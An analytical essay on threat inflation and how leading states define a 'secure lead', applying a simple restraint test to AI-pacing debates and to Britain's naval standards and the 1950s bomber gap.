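# Threat inflation and shifting standards for a secure technological lead

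## What a secure lead is and what threat inflation means

A state that leads its rivals in a dangerous technology has reasons both to keep developing it and to stop. Continuing protects the state against its rivals, while stopping or slowing down limits the technology's other dangers, such as accidents, an arms race or the loss of control over what the state has built. Leading states have often tried to satisfy both concerns by promising to hold back once they are safely ahead. But someone must decide when the lead is safe, and it is usually the leading state itself, which has incomplete information about a rival that hides its progress and takes advice from people who may gain or lose by the answer.

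The AI company Anthropic has made a written promise of this kind in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Although the delay requires clear evidence to start, the promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Anthropic does not specify the size of a significant lead, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for a delay are met. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. Under an earlier, firmer version of the policy, as Williams and Freund describe it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had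 committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Governments have rarely been so explicit, so it helps to take the promise apart.

### A test for holding back

A lead is how far one state is ahead of its nearest rival in a technology. Its measure is the quantity used to express it, such as weapons, months, product generations, or resources like compute, the computing power available for training and running AI systems. Changing the measure can change which state appears to be ahead. In *The Race to What?*, a newsletter essay on competition with China, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a lead in AI covers, how large it is, and how long it lasts, questions that apply to any technology.

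Restraint means that a state chooses, alone or by agreement, not to build, test, deploy or advance something it could. Restraint can be partial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes "pacing", in which AI companies would keep training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The required margin is the lead a state says it must still have after holding back. A lead is secure if it still meets the required margin after allowing for error in the estimate and for the part of the lead lost by holding back.

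These definitions fit into one line. The test below is an illustration devised for this account, and does not come from any government's doctrine. Hold back only if

*L* − *e* − *c* ≥ *M*

where *L* is the best estimate of the lead, *e* is the allowance for error in that estimate, *c* is the ground given up, and *M* is the required margin, all in the same unit.

Suppose analysts put a country's lead at six months but think it could be as short as three. Then *L* = 6 and *e* = 3. The government is considering a two-month pause, during which the rival will continue at full speed, so *c* = 2. It wants to be at least one month ahead when the pause ends, so *M* = 1. The left side is 6 − 3 − 2 = 1, which equals *M*, so the lead just meets the standard.

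With the same numbers, the country can hold back by at most *L* − *e* − *M*, or two months. It could stop completely for two months or work at half speed for four. *c* shrinks if the rival also slows down, and falls to zero if the two slow down equally. Amodei's claim that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead amounts to a claim that *c* can stay small. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, gives a reason why *c* might be small even without a deal: failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set back at least one leading American company by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid some of that delay.

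Now keep *L* at six months and see how easily the result changes.

Suppose the analysts lose a good source inside the rival's programme. Their best guess is still six months, but they now think the lead could be as short as two, so *e* rises to 4. The left side drops to zero and the test fails, although the rival has done nothing new. A change of habit has the same effect as a lost source. Under worst-case planning, a state sizes its own forces against the most dangerous plausible rival, not the most likely one, which in practice means making *e* as large as anyone can defend. Theft is an extreme case. Parrack argues that the American lead in AI is "functionally illusory" if China can copy or steal most of it overnight. On that view *e* is nearly as large as *L*, and almost no restraint is affordable until security improves. (Parrack's conclusion is that slowing down would buy time for improving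 it, so the same fact can support either side.)

Or suppose that the intelligence stays the same, but the government decides that it needs to be three months ahead instead of one. The left side is still 1, *M* is now 3, and the test fails. This change is harder to argue with, because *M* is a judgement about how much superiority is enough, and intelligence can't prove it wrong. A government that wants the largest lead it can get has not set a value for *M*, so no lead will ever satisfy it.

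Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, is at the other end. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the United States should first pause and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. The United States should resume only if that fails and China seems determined to race, and then "as slowly as possible without losing to China". This sets *M* close to zero, but the test is still hard to pass. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so *c* far exceeds *L* and an international agreement is probably necessary.

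The last way to change the answer is to replace the measure. Officials may accept that the country is six months ahead in research but argue that the lead should be measured in factories, deployed weapons or trained engineers instead. The six-month estimate is then still correct but no longer relevant. The new measure needs its own *L*, *e*, *c* and *M*, so whether the lead is secure has to be argued again.

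A new measure of the lead can also favour restraint. The United States looks insecure if its lead is measured in research and development, where it is a few months ahead. Parrack's case for slowing down depends on measuring the lead in compute instead. The United States has an advantage there of about nine to one, which Parrack takes to be worth a comfortable several years. Whether compute is the better measure depends on how well it converts into whatever the United States is afraid of losing.

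So a leader that changes one of these terms isn't necessarily acting in bad faith. Losing a source is a good reason to raise *e*, and a technology in which small leads compound quickly may be a good reason to raise *M*. But a leader that always finds a new reason when the old standard is met will never have to keep its promise. Telling these cases apart requires looking at what the leader knew at the time and what it told others, including whether it exaggerated.

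### Threat inflation and its neighbours

*American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009), a collection of essays written largely in response to the Iraq War, defines threat inflation as an attempt by elites to raise more alarm about the size or urgency of a danger than "a disinterested analysis would justify". The standard is what an analyst with nothing to gain would conclude from the evidence, which may differ a good deal from what later turned out to be true.

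Thrall and Cramer concede that many scholars, including some of their own contributors, find the definition imperfect. One problem is that the disinterested analyst is hard to find. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter on why American leaders exaggerate dangers, points out that few organisations can afford the surveillance needed to know where foreign missiles are, so most information about threats comes from the government or from analysts tied to it. Another problem is that the word "attempt" suggests a purpose, but officials often persuade themselves before they persuade anyone else. A more workable version leaves out motive and defines threat inflation as presenting a danger as larger or more urgent than the evidence available at the time supports.

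By contrast, Rosenberg (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, makes motive part of the definition of inflation, which is knowingly exaggerating a threat in order to persuade. Rosenberg uses the term "threat emphasis" for cases where a politician sincerely believes the danger is massive and appeals to fear to get others to act. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but, as Rosenberg acknowledges, it is hard to apply without knowing what the speaker intended. During the Iraq War, for example, US defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld sent staff a memo urging them to "keep elevating the threat". The memo shows a campaign to persuade, but not whether Rumsfeld thought the threat was smaller than the campaign made it sound.

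The broader definition also covers exaggeration that contains no false statement. The Cato chapter gives the example of someone who warns a beginner skiing the gentle slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches. The speaker tells true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies but doesn't mention that an avalanche in New Hampshire is very unlikely. Officials do the same when they describe a worst case without saying how likely it is.

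The six-month lead shows how threat inflation differs from the things people confuse it with. The analysts reported that their country was probably six months ahead, but possibly only three. A minister who announces that the country is three months ahead has inflated the threat by presenting the cautious figure as the estimate. The minister may not even notice, because three months was in the report and felt like the responsible number to use.

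Suppose instead that the report is wrong. The real lead is a year, but the analysts wrote six months because they had little evidence. If they weighed that evidence fairly, this is honest error. Even the most careful estimates can contain such errors. *Intelligence Estimates* (Best, 2006), a study for the US Congress, notes that formal American estimates have occasionally proved unreliable because they rested on too little evidence. The remedy is better intelligence, which would not stop a minister from misreporting a good estimate.

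Deception is deliberate only if the speaker knows the claim is false. A minister who has read the report and announces that the rival has already caught up is deceiving the public. Proof usually comes only later, from memoirs and archives. A Cato Institute study of threat inflation recounts one such case from 1948. General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Berlin, sent a cable warning that war in Europe could come with "dramatic suddenness". Clay admitted years later that superiors had asked for the cable, although nothing in Moscow's posture pointed to such a war. Under the broader definition, this kind of deception is the worst form of threat inflation but not the typical one.

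Prudent insurance can look like threat inflation from outside, since both lead a government to spend money on a danger that will probably never arrive. The difference is that a government buying insurance says how likely the danger is, so a legislature can ask whether the protection is worth the cost. For example, a government can say that its lead is probably six months but could be three, and that it will pay for a programme that would keep it safe even with a three-month lead. The Cato chapter concedes that prudent warning is hard to tell from inflation, especially when the speaker's job is to warn.

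### Judging a forecast by what its makers knew

The fact that a warning proved wrong does not by itself show that anyone inflated it. In the 1950s, for example, American politicians and officials warned of a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", in which the United States allegedly trailed the Soviet Union, and neither gap turned out to exist.

Suppose analysts give a 30% chance that a rival will have 500 missiles in three years, and the rival builds only 50. That doesn't make the forecast a bad one, since an event with a 30% chance should fail to happen 70% of the time. The rival may also have planned to build 500 and then changed its mind, perhaps because of how the leader responded to the forecast. An official who presented the 30% chance as a certainty would have inflated the threat even if the rival had gone on to build all 500.

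Thrall and Cramer report that realist scholars, who explain state behaviour by the insecurity of a world with no higher authority, take this point much further. These scholars argue that hindsight may show that an estimate was too high, but not that it was insincere, unreasonable or implausible, and that it is usually impossible to know which estimates were implausible at the time. Taken literally, this would make threat inflation almost impossible to prove. That is too pessimistic where the records survive, because historians can often compare what officials said in public with what their own analysts had told them in private at the same date, even if they cannot establish what a perfectly disinterested analyst would have concluded.

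For the United States, the most useful record is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed judgement of the intelligence agencies on a question. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* describes the present procedure. An intelligence officer circulates a paper defining the key questions, a drafter writes a text, and experts from the agencies comment on it. Representatives of the agencies then meet to go through the text, and the heads of the agencies consider the result before it goes to the president, senior policymakers and the intelligence committees of Congress. The conclusions count as the official position of the Director of National Intelligence. During the Cold War, they counted as the position of the Director of Central Intelligence.

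Agreement among agencies can hide much disagreement, so the dissents matter. An agency that rejects a judgement can have its own view recorded in the text or in what officials call a "footnote". The Congressional Research Service, which published Best's study, notes that the law now requires alternative views wherever the council overseeing the estimates considers them appropriate. The dissenting agency may have its own budget to protect, so its view is not necessarily disinterested. But a dissent does show which other figures the government had at the time, so an official who quoted the high number from an estimate cannot claim that nobody had thought of the lower one in its footnotes.

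## Britain's naval lead and its changing standard, 1889–1922

Governments argued over how large a lead they needed long before nuclear weapons or National Intelligence Estimates existed. At the end of the nineteenth century Britain had the world's largest navy, a small army and a population that relied partly on imported food, so it could have lost a war by losing control of the sea. From 1889 its ministers stated publicly how far ahead the navy had to be, and the margin they required both rose and fell over the next three decades.

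### The two-power standard

In the spring of 1889 the government asked the House of Commons to approve £21.5 million for new warships, according to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates. This led to the Naval Defence Act. That year Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, said Britain should always have a fleet "equal to a combination of any two great Powers" that might be brought against it, according to a later debate, Hansard's *Naval Defence Two-Power Standard*. Hansard's *British and Foreign Navies* records that Lord George Hamilton, who ran the navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, promised it would reach this level "in fighting power" by 1894.

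Britain already met the standard on one measure, the tonnage of its armoured ships. According to Hansard, a critic of the programme in May 1889 quoted ministers' own earlier forecast that by April 1890 Britain would have 311,000 tons of armoured ships, France 184,000 and Italy 100,000. Britain would then have more than the next two navies combined before it had finished any of the new ships. Tonnage is a crude guide to fighting power, though, since an old ironclad counts for as much as a modern ship of the same size.

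In December 1893 Hamilton, now in opposition, called equality with the next two navies in Europe, those of France and Russia, the "minimum standard of security" in a speech recorded in Hansard. The minimum later rose. Lord Cawdor, First Lord in 1905, defined the standard as a lead of at least 10% over the next two navies combined. The Navy League, a pressure group for a stronger fleet, backed that definition in November 1908, as the Gisborne Times reported in *The British Navy* (1908).

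On 12 November 1908 an opposition MP asked the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, whether he accepted "a preponderance of 10 per cent." over the next two powers in capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Asquith said yes (Hansard, 1908). Eleven days later he agreed that this meant the two strongest powers anywhere in the world, so the United States counted (Hansard, 1908). The promise looked cheap at the time, since between the two answers Asquith had told another MP that the Admiralty saw no need for extra ships that year (Hansard, 1908).

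### How *Dreadnought* changed the count

Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. It carried ten 12-inch guns, where earlier battleships usually had four, and was faster than any of them. Navies soon began to count ships of this type separately. Britain had far more of the older ships than anyone else, but Sondhaus argues in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the new ship made all earlier designs obsolete and so eliminated that advantage. Germany, which was expanding its fleet under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, could now compete in a class where Britain had only a short head start.

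*Dreadnought* did not eliminate Britain's advantage in older battleships. Reginald McKenna, First Lord in 1909, said in a debate recorded in Hansard (1909) that the ship had shortened the older ships' lives without making them obsolete, much as a new machine does to a manufacturer's existing plant. His successor, Winston Churchill, said in Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1912-13* that British superiority would be greater if every dreadnought in the world sank that night. Britain could not have preserved the old measure of naval strength for long by declining to build *Dreadnought*, because the United States was already planning battleships armed in the same way.

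The Liberal government that took office in December 1905 used the head start to build less. Its predecessors had recommended four capital ships a year. The Liberals, many of whom had campaigned for social spending instead of arms, ordered three, then three again, then two, partly hoping to encourage a general reduction at the Hague peace conference of 1907. Sondhaus writes that Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head, didn't think he could justify more than two for 1908, since Britain expected to lead Germany by ten to five in 1910. Germany raised its own rate from three ships a year to four.

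### The naval scare of 1909

The 1909 scare began with an estimate of what German factories could produce. *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* (Seligmann, 2010) reconstructs it from Admiralty papers. The slowest part of building a dreadnought was making the heavy guns and their mountings, so British naval attachés in Berlin watched the Krupp arms works at Essen as well as the shipyards. In July 1908 the Director of Naval Intelligence, Captain Edmond Slade, concluded that Krupp's new workshops would let Germany start eight or nine battleships a year. The Admiralty had recently put Britain's maximum at six. Slade's conclusion caused no panic, because Germany had shown no sign of using the capacity. American analysts would later estimate Soviet bomber numbers from factory capacity too.

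In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that the German navy had already assigned two battleships of the 1909 programme to builders, about six months early. The British attaché, Captain Herbert Heath, confirmed the story and then reported that the yards were collecting materials. In February 1909 Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who now worked for the arms firm Vickers, tried to visit the Schichau yard in Danzig. He was refused entry, so he walked out onto the ice in front of the yard and saw work under way on a battleship whose contract was not due until April.

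Popular accounts give a larger part to H. H. Mulliner, the manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, a gunmaker that stood to profit from a bigger British programme. Mulliner wrote to the Admiralty in May 1906 that Krupp was expanding. The officer who handled the letter wanted confirmation from "an unprejudiced source", and the Admiralty had already known of the expansion since 1905. When Mulliner wrote again in July 1908, Slade noted that the information only confirmed existing reports. Mulliner became famous for the letters he sent to newspapers from August 1909, after the government had decided what to build. Seligmann makes a good case that Mulliner did not cause the scare. But Dawson had a similar commercial interest, since Vickers also sold guns and warships, and the Admiralty seems to have trusted him because he had served in the navy.

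On 16 March 1909 McKenna asked the Commons for four dreadnoughts, and for the power to order four more if Germany kept building ahead of schedule. Britain would have 16 by spring 1912, or 20 with the extra ships, and the argument was over how many Germany would have by then.

| German dreadnoughts by spring 1912 | Whose figure | What Germany would have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | Government | Finish the ships for which it was already gathering materials |
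| 17 | Government, as a possibility | Start the following year's four ships early as well |
| 21 | Arthur Balfour, leader of the opposition | Start eight ships in 1909, as Balfour believed it had in 1908 |
| 25 | Balfour, as an outer limit | Start four more on 1 April 1910 |
| 10 | Actual number, according to Seligmann | |

Balfour argued that the Admiralty had already been wrong once about German shipbuilding and might be wrong again. Asquith, who spoke after him, called 13 German ships "a certainty" and told the House that Germany had declared it did not intend to accelerate construction. He added that this was not a binding pledge and that Germany could change its mind without bad faith.

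Outside Parliament, the demand became "We want eight and we won't wait". David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, and Churchill, then president of the Board of Trade, wanted no more than four. The admirals on the Board of Admiralty let it be known that they would resign together if ministers ignored their warnings. In July, McKenna announced that the government would build the second four. Seligmann credits the Admiralty's intelligence with winning over the cabinet, although McKenna also publicly cited new dreadnought programmes in Italy and Austria-Hungary.

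The forecast began to look doubtful within a year. McKenna had expected Germany to complete the ships of its 1908 programme in the autumn of 1910, but the official German dates that the government gave Parliament ran from June to August 1911 (Hansard, 1910). Sondhaus finds that Germany laid down only one dreadnought early, the *Oldenburg*, and only by a month. Meanwhile, the annual British navy estimates had risen from £35.1 million to the £40.6 million that McKenna presented to Parliament (Hansard, 1910).

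### How far the evidence supported the alarm

Lloyd George privately dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip". A 1912 article in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past blamed the panic on false information and imaginative journalism, and complained of the private profits that followed. Party politics also helped spread the alarm. Sondhaus shows that the opposition disliked the Liberals' welfare plans and had been attacking the party over the navy since early 1908.

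None of this shows that the reports were false, and Seligmann argues that their central claim was true. Tirpitz admitted to the Reichstag, the German parliament, that he had promised two contracts months early. There is also good evidence that the Admiralty believed its own claims. McKenna had opposed naval spending when he arrived there, and he staked his career on reversing his position. One of the admirals gave the same figures of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a fellow officer, whom he had no reason to mislead.

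The Admiralty's mistake was to assume that ships begun early would be ready early. German yards took 36 to 40 months to build a large warship, because the navy's procurement rules caused delays and a monopoly supplier delivered armour late. The Admiralty knew little about these delays, although it knew a lot about the factories. Germany had also not yet finished a dreadnought, so the Admiralty had no completed example to time. Seligmann calls the error understandable and thinks the admirals were probably being prudent. They had caught Tirpitz doing something he had always denied, so they stopped relying on his assurances. "The fact is we must have a large margin against lying", Fisher wrote. The discovery gave Britain a reason to raise *e*, the allowance for error in the earlier test.

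That is a strong defence against the charge of fabrication, but a weaker defence of the forecast. A harmless explanation for Germany's early start on ships was available at the time. In August 1908 Fisher had passed on a report that the Germans might start an extra ship because their dockyards were short of work, and Tirpitz later gave a similar reason for the early start at Danzig. Tirpitz also told the Reichstag in March 1909 that Germany would have only 13 dreadnoughts in the autumn of 1912, according to a report in Papers Past. The Admiralty had grounds to doubt him, but not to be certain that Germany would have 13 by the spring.

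Ministers handled the figure of 17 better. They described it as a possibility and asked for four ships to be ordered only if needed, which is close to the prudent insurance described earlier. Balfour said the "probability" was 21 if Germany kept up its recent pace, which is closer to threat inflation.

### From two powers to one

Two months after the scare, Asquith told the Commons that the two-power standard was an "academic" question for the moment, because the combined strength of any two rival navies was "very far below" Britain's. His claim was consistent with the March warnings only because the measure had changed. He was now counting whole fleets and allowing for their distance from Britain, while the March debate had focused on dreadnoughts.

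The quarrel was over whether the two-power standard included the United States. At Easter Churchill had published a letter calling it "absurd" to build ships against the Americans and saying that the standard currently had "no meaning", since no two naval powers were likely to combine against Britain. Opposition MPs reminded Asquith of his promise to count the two strongest powers wherever they were. Asquith insisted that he had withdrawn nothing, but then said that the United States "would not count under existing conditions". It had more battleships than Germany, but they were 3,000 miles away with no coaling stations in between. He also quoted Balfour's 1896 warning that no country could be safe if every country armed against extreme cases.

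Churchill, by then First Lord of the Admiralty, replaced the two-power standard in March 1912. He said that in recent years the Admiralty had actually followed a standard of "a 60 per cent. superiority" over Germany in dreadnoughts, based on the existing German navy law. The two-power standard had made sense when France and Russia were the next two naval powers and also the most likely enemies, but Britain had since settled its main disputes with both.

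It is hard to say whether the new standard was lower, because that depends on whether the old one counted the United States. If Germany had 10 dreadnoughts, the United States 8 and the next European navy 4, for example, a 10% lead over the next two navies would require about 20 British ships with the United States included and about 15 without it. Churchill's standard, a 60% lead over Germany, would require 16. Churchill said that a two-power standard limited to Europe would be "wholly inadequate".

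The 60% was also temporary. Churchill explained that it was enough only because Britain had so many older battleships, and that the ratio for new ships would have to rise as these lost their value. If Germany added ships to its programme, Britain would lay down two for each of them. He also offered that if Germany skipped the three ships he expected it to start in 1913, Britain would skip five. Both countries would save money and Britain would give up none of its relative lead, so *c*, the ground lost through restraint, would be close to zero. Germany did not take up the offer. In February 1913 Churchill confirmed that Britain would have its 60% by the end of March (Hansard, 1913), and both countries went on building.

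The First World War removed the German fleet and left Britain with heavy debts, much of them owed to the United States. The United States had also begun a programme of 16 battleships and battlecruisers in 1916. In 1920 Britain adopted a one-power standard, under which its navy would be no weaker than any other. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 formalised parity between Britain and the United States by allowing each 525,000 tons of capital ships. Japan was allowed 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty also stopped most new construction of such ships for ten years.

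Cost and changed alignments explain most of this decline. Friendship with France and Russia made the old two-power rule pointless, and by 1922 Britain could not afford to outbuild the United States. Judgements that Britain was safe also mattered twice, when Fisher accepted the small programme for 1908 and when the cabinet told the armed services in August 1919 to assume that there would be no great war for ten years. But both suited governments that already wanted to spend less, and the 1919 instruction was a guide for drawing up smaller budgets.

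Alignment also determined which lead Britain gave up. The treaty allowed Japan and France, the next two naval powers after the United States, a combined 490,000 tons, 7% less than Britain. Britain still met the two-power standard of 1889 if the United States did not count, which had been Asquith's position in 1909.

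## The bomber gap, 1954–1957

The British Admiralty based its 1909 forecast on what German factories could build. In the mid-1950s, American analysts used much the same reasoning to predict how many Soviet bombers would soon be able to reach the United States, and their error was much larger. A few years earlier, they had made a serious mistake in the other direction.

### The atomic bomb that came early

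The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates had repeated its view that mid-1953 was the most probable date, as Steury (2005) recounts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. According to the National Security Archive, the office gave the same date again after the test, three days before President Truman announced that the test had taken place.

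US intelligence analysts had done better in their first estimate, in 1946, when they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a July 1948 memorandum to the president reproduced by Atomic Archive, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable.

The analysts chose the later date mainly because prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore, and they assumed that the shortage would hold the programme back. In January 1947, however, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure, in such quantities, could only be for making uranium metal, and there was enough of it for perhaps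 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts kept their estimate of the ore and discounted the calcium, concluding that Soviet reserves could not support a programme of that size. They also used the American bomb project as a timetable, although the Soviet scientists had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

The test helped prompt Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb and NSC 68, a government paper of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. It also helped lead the CIA, in late 1950, to break up the office that had got the test's date wrong. Steury finds that the missed bomb was the main specific failure the office's critics cited, though the office had also failed to foresee the Korean War.

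After this, analysts had good reason to raise *e*, the allowance for error in the earlier test, and could easily conclude that underestimating the Soviet Union was the dangerous mistake. But the episode also showed that a general argument about what the Soviet Union could do should not outweigh specific evidence of what it was doing. In the bomber forecasts, analysts let the general argument prevail again, this time overestimating the Soviet Union.

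### The Bisons over Moscow

At the time, "heavy bomber" meant a plane that could fly to another continent, drop its bombs and return. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had only medium bombers, which could reach North America only on one-way missions. At the May Day parade of 1954 it showed the Bison, a four-engined jet that seemed to come close to the new American B-52. That year American analysts projected that the Soviet Union would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of the agency's work on Soviet forces.

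In 1955 observers at an air display in Moscow counted at least 20 Bison bombers flying past. They were apparently seeing the same 10 aircraft, which had circled round and flown past again in different formations. Those 10 were probably all the Bisons in existence. Accounts usually place this flypast at Aviation Day in July, although the CIA's historians also mention the May Day display. In July the Soviet Union also showed a second heavy bomber, the propeller-driven Bear, for the first time.

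By March 1956 the forecast had grown much larger. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), a National Intelligence Estimate, put current strength at about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959.

The following month Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who had been the first secretary of the Air Force, opened hearings on American airpower. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the country's long-range bombers, told the senators that under existing plans the Soviet bomber force would overtake his own by the end of the decade. That summer Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, largely to build B-52s faster.

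The gap depended heavily on the choice of measure. It was predicted for a few years ahead and counted only heavy bombers. The United States also had more than a thousand B-47s, medium bombers that could reach Soviet targets from overseas bases or by refuelling in the air. The Soviet Union had no comparable bases near the United States, and American analysts had not yet found any tanker aircraft in its operational units.

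### From a fly-past to a fleet

In the March 1956 estimate, the analysts called their evidence "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary" and said they had also relied on their judgement of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They reasoned that the Soviet Union had to be able to strike American nuclear forces and that its missiles would not be ready in time, so it would put substantial effort into long-range bombers. They added that they could not say with confidence that it would have the forces they described.

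To project the size of a bomber fleet from a fly-past, an analyst first estimates how many aircraft the rival owns from the number seen. Some of any force is always under repair or in training, so 20 Bisons in the air suggested as many as 40 in all. The analyst then estimates how much factory floor space the rival has and how much of it could go to heavy bombers. Output from the same space should rise as workers get faster with practice. A common rule of thumb in the American aircraft industry was that each doubling of the total number built cut the labour needed per aircraft by about a fifth.

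An analyst who predicts a rival's forces from what it could build must also assume that it wants to build them. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to follow the American path, from its copy of the wartime B-29 to mass production of something like the B-52. But the Soviet air force's traditional role was to support armies, and it had shown little interest in heavy bombers before the Second World War.

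The numbers in the example below are invented. Two analysts forecast a rival's fleet three years ahead. The second assumes twice as many bombers at the start and sets each of the four production assumptions 30% higher than the first.

| Assumption | First analyst | Second analyst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bombers already built | 20 | 40 |
| Factory space, in units of 100,000 square metres | 2 | 2.6 |
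| Share of the space used for heavy bombers | 50% | 65% |
| Bombers a month from each unit of space, at first | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| Average gain from practice | × 1.2 | × 1.56 |
| Resulting output a month | 3 | 8.6 |
| Fleet after 36 months | 128 | 348 |

None of the second analyst's production assumptions differs much from the first's, and each might look reasonable on its own. But the differences multiply, and 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 is nearly 2.9. The second forecast is 220 bombers higher, and only 20 of those come from the larger starting count. If the rival had inflated that count by flying the same aircraft past twice, the trick would directly account for less than a tenth of the difference. It could have a larger indirect effect by convincing the analyst that mass production had begun.

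### What Eisenhower knew and could not say

The U-2 was a CIA reconnaissance aircraft that could photograph the Soviet Union from above 69,000 feet. Eisenhower believed that the Soviet Union would treat a flight by military pilots as an act of war, so Air Force reservists resigned and flew as civilians, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *U-2 Mission*. The first flight over the Soviet Union, on 4 July 1956, was sent to count Bison bombers at major airfields, and the second continued the search the next day, according to the Cold War Museum.

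The Air Force had claimed the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bisons. The July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and interpreters found no Bisons at any of them, according to the CIA's history of the U-2 (1992). The interpreters finished their first evaluation at the end of August, too late to affect the vote in Congress. But the White House used the results to turn down Air Force requests for still more B-52s to "catch up".

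This was strong evidence against a force of 100, though not quite proof, since analysts thought the Soviet long-range air force had about 27 home bases. Eisenhower could learn less from it about the Soviet force in 1959 or 1960, because empty airfields don't show how many bombers factories will build over the next three years.

Eisenhower could not use even this much information in public. The Soviet Union had tracked the flights on radar and protested on 10 July. He stopped the flights and ordered that nobody mention the project outside the executive branch. He worried about how Americans would react if they learned their country had violated international law, and told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that losing the public's confidence would be worse than Soviet protests. The government told Moscow that no "military planes" had flown over the Soviet Union, which was literally true.

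In November 1956 the CIA began issuing lower figures for Bison production, based on the photographs, without naming the source. Some suspicious members of Congress suggested that someone had inflated the old figures to win money for the Air Force, or that the White House had ordered lower ones to save money. Nobody who knew about the photographs could answer them, so the dispute continued without the evidence that would have done most to settle it. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) notes that Eisenhower took heavy criticism for playing down the danger.

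### The forecast outlives the photographs

The CIA's U-2 historians write that the photographs ended the controversy over Soviet bomber strength, at least for those who could see them. But in January 1957, six months after the first flights, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957) raised the agencies' forecast to 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960.

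The Army's intelligence chief dissented in a footnote, arguing that reaching 500 Bisons by mid-1960 would take more than 10 a month. Soviet units had about 40 in October 1956, and production was running at two or three a month and had hardly changed for some time. To reach 500, the Soviet Union would have to switch other factories to the Bison soon and run all of them at close to their best possible rate. The Army proposed a range of 180 to 500 Bisons, with the lower figure based roughly on current production. It still expected at least 240 Bears, so its lowest total was 420 heavy bombers.

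Secrecy may explain part of the delay. The CIA's security office considered the U-2 material too sensitive for the agency's own publications, and many analysts who could have used it never saw it. The forecast was also very hard to correct with photographs of airfields. In May 1957, the agencies admitted in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* that an error in the current count would change the 1960 figure only slightly, because the forecast rested mainly on arguments about what the Soviet Union needed.

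In the same month the CIA's Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the drafting, checked the forecasts against newer evidence. The previous August's estimate had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in units by mid-1957. The board now thought there were 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, and wrote that this cast doubt on the figure of 800, according to the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957). But it advised against an immediate correction because it wanted several more months of evidence and doubted that it was wise to revise the bomber figures separately from the other military forecasts. The official forecast stood for another six months.

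The CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* corrected the earlier forecasts in November 1957. The agencies cut the numbers again a year later, and the president's son, who worked on the White House staff, compared the two forecasts in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The table adds the earlier forecasts and the best available figures for actual Soviet numbers. The ranges from November 1957 onwards include tankers.

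| Middle of year | Forecast made in 1956 or January 1957 | Forecast of November 1957 | Forecast of 1958 | Actual heavy bombers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | 220 | 90–150 | | About 90 |
| 1958 | | 150–250 | 100–125 | About 100–125 |
| 1959 | 700 | 250–450 | 100–150 | Under 200 |
| 1960 | 800 | 400–600 | 100–200 | Under 200 |
| 1961 | | 400–600 | 150–250 | Under 200 |
| 1962 | | 400–600 | 200–300 | Under 200 |

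The ceiling of 200 bombers comes from the final totals in the CIA's history of the bomber gap. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons, and its long-range air force kept about 100 Bears.

The November 1957 ranges show how reluctant the agencies were to give up their estimates of a larger fleet. They had unusually good evidence from the only factory known to make Bisons, which had completed 65 by mid-1957. Together with the Bears, that meant about 90 heavy bombers in operational units. The upper figure of 150 assumed a second Bison factory, for which the analysts had "almost no evidence".

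### The Air Force, the Army and the CIA

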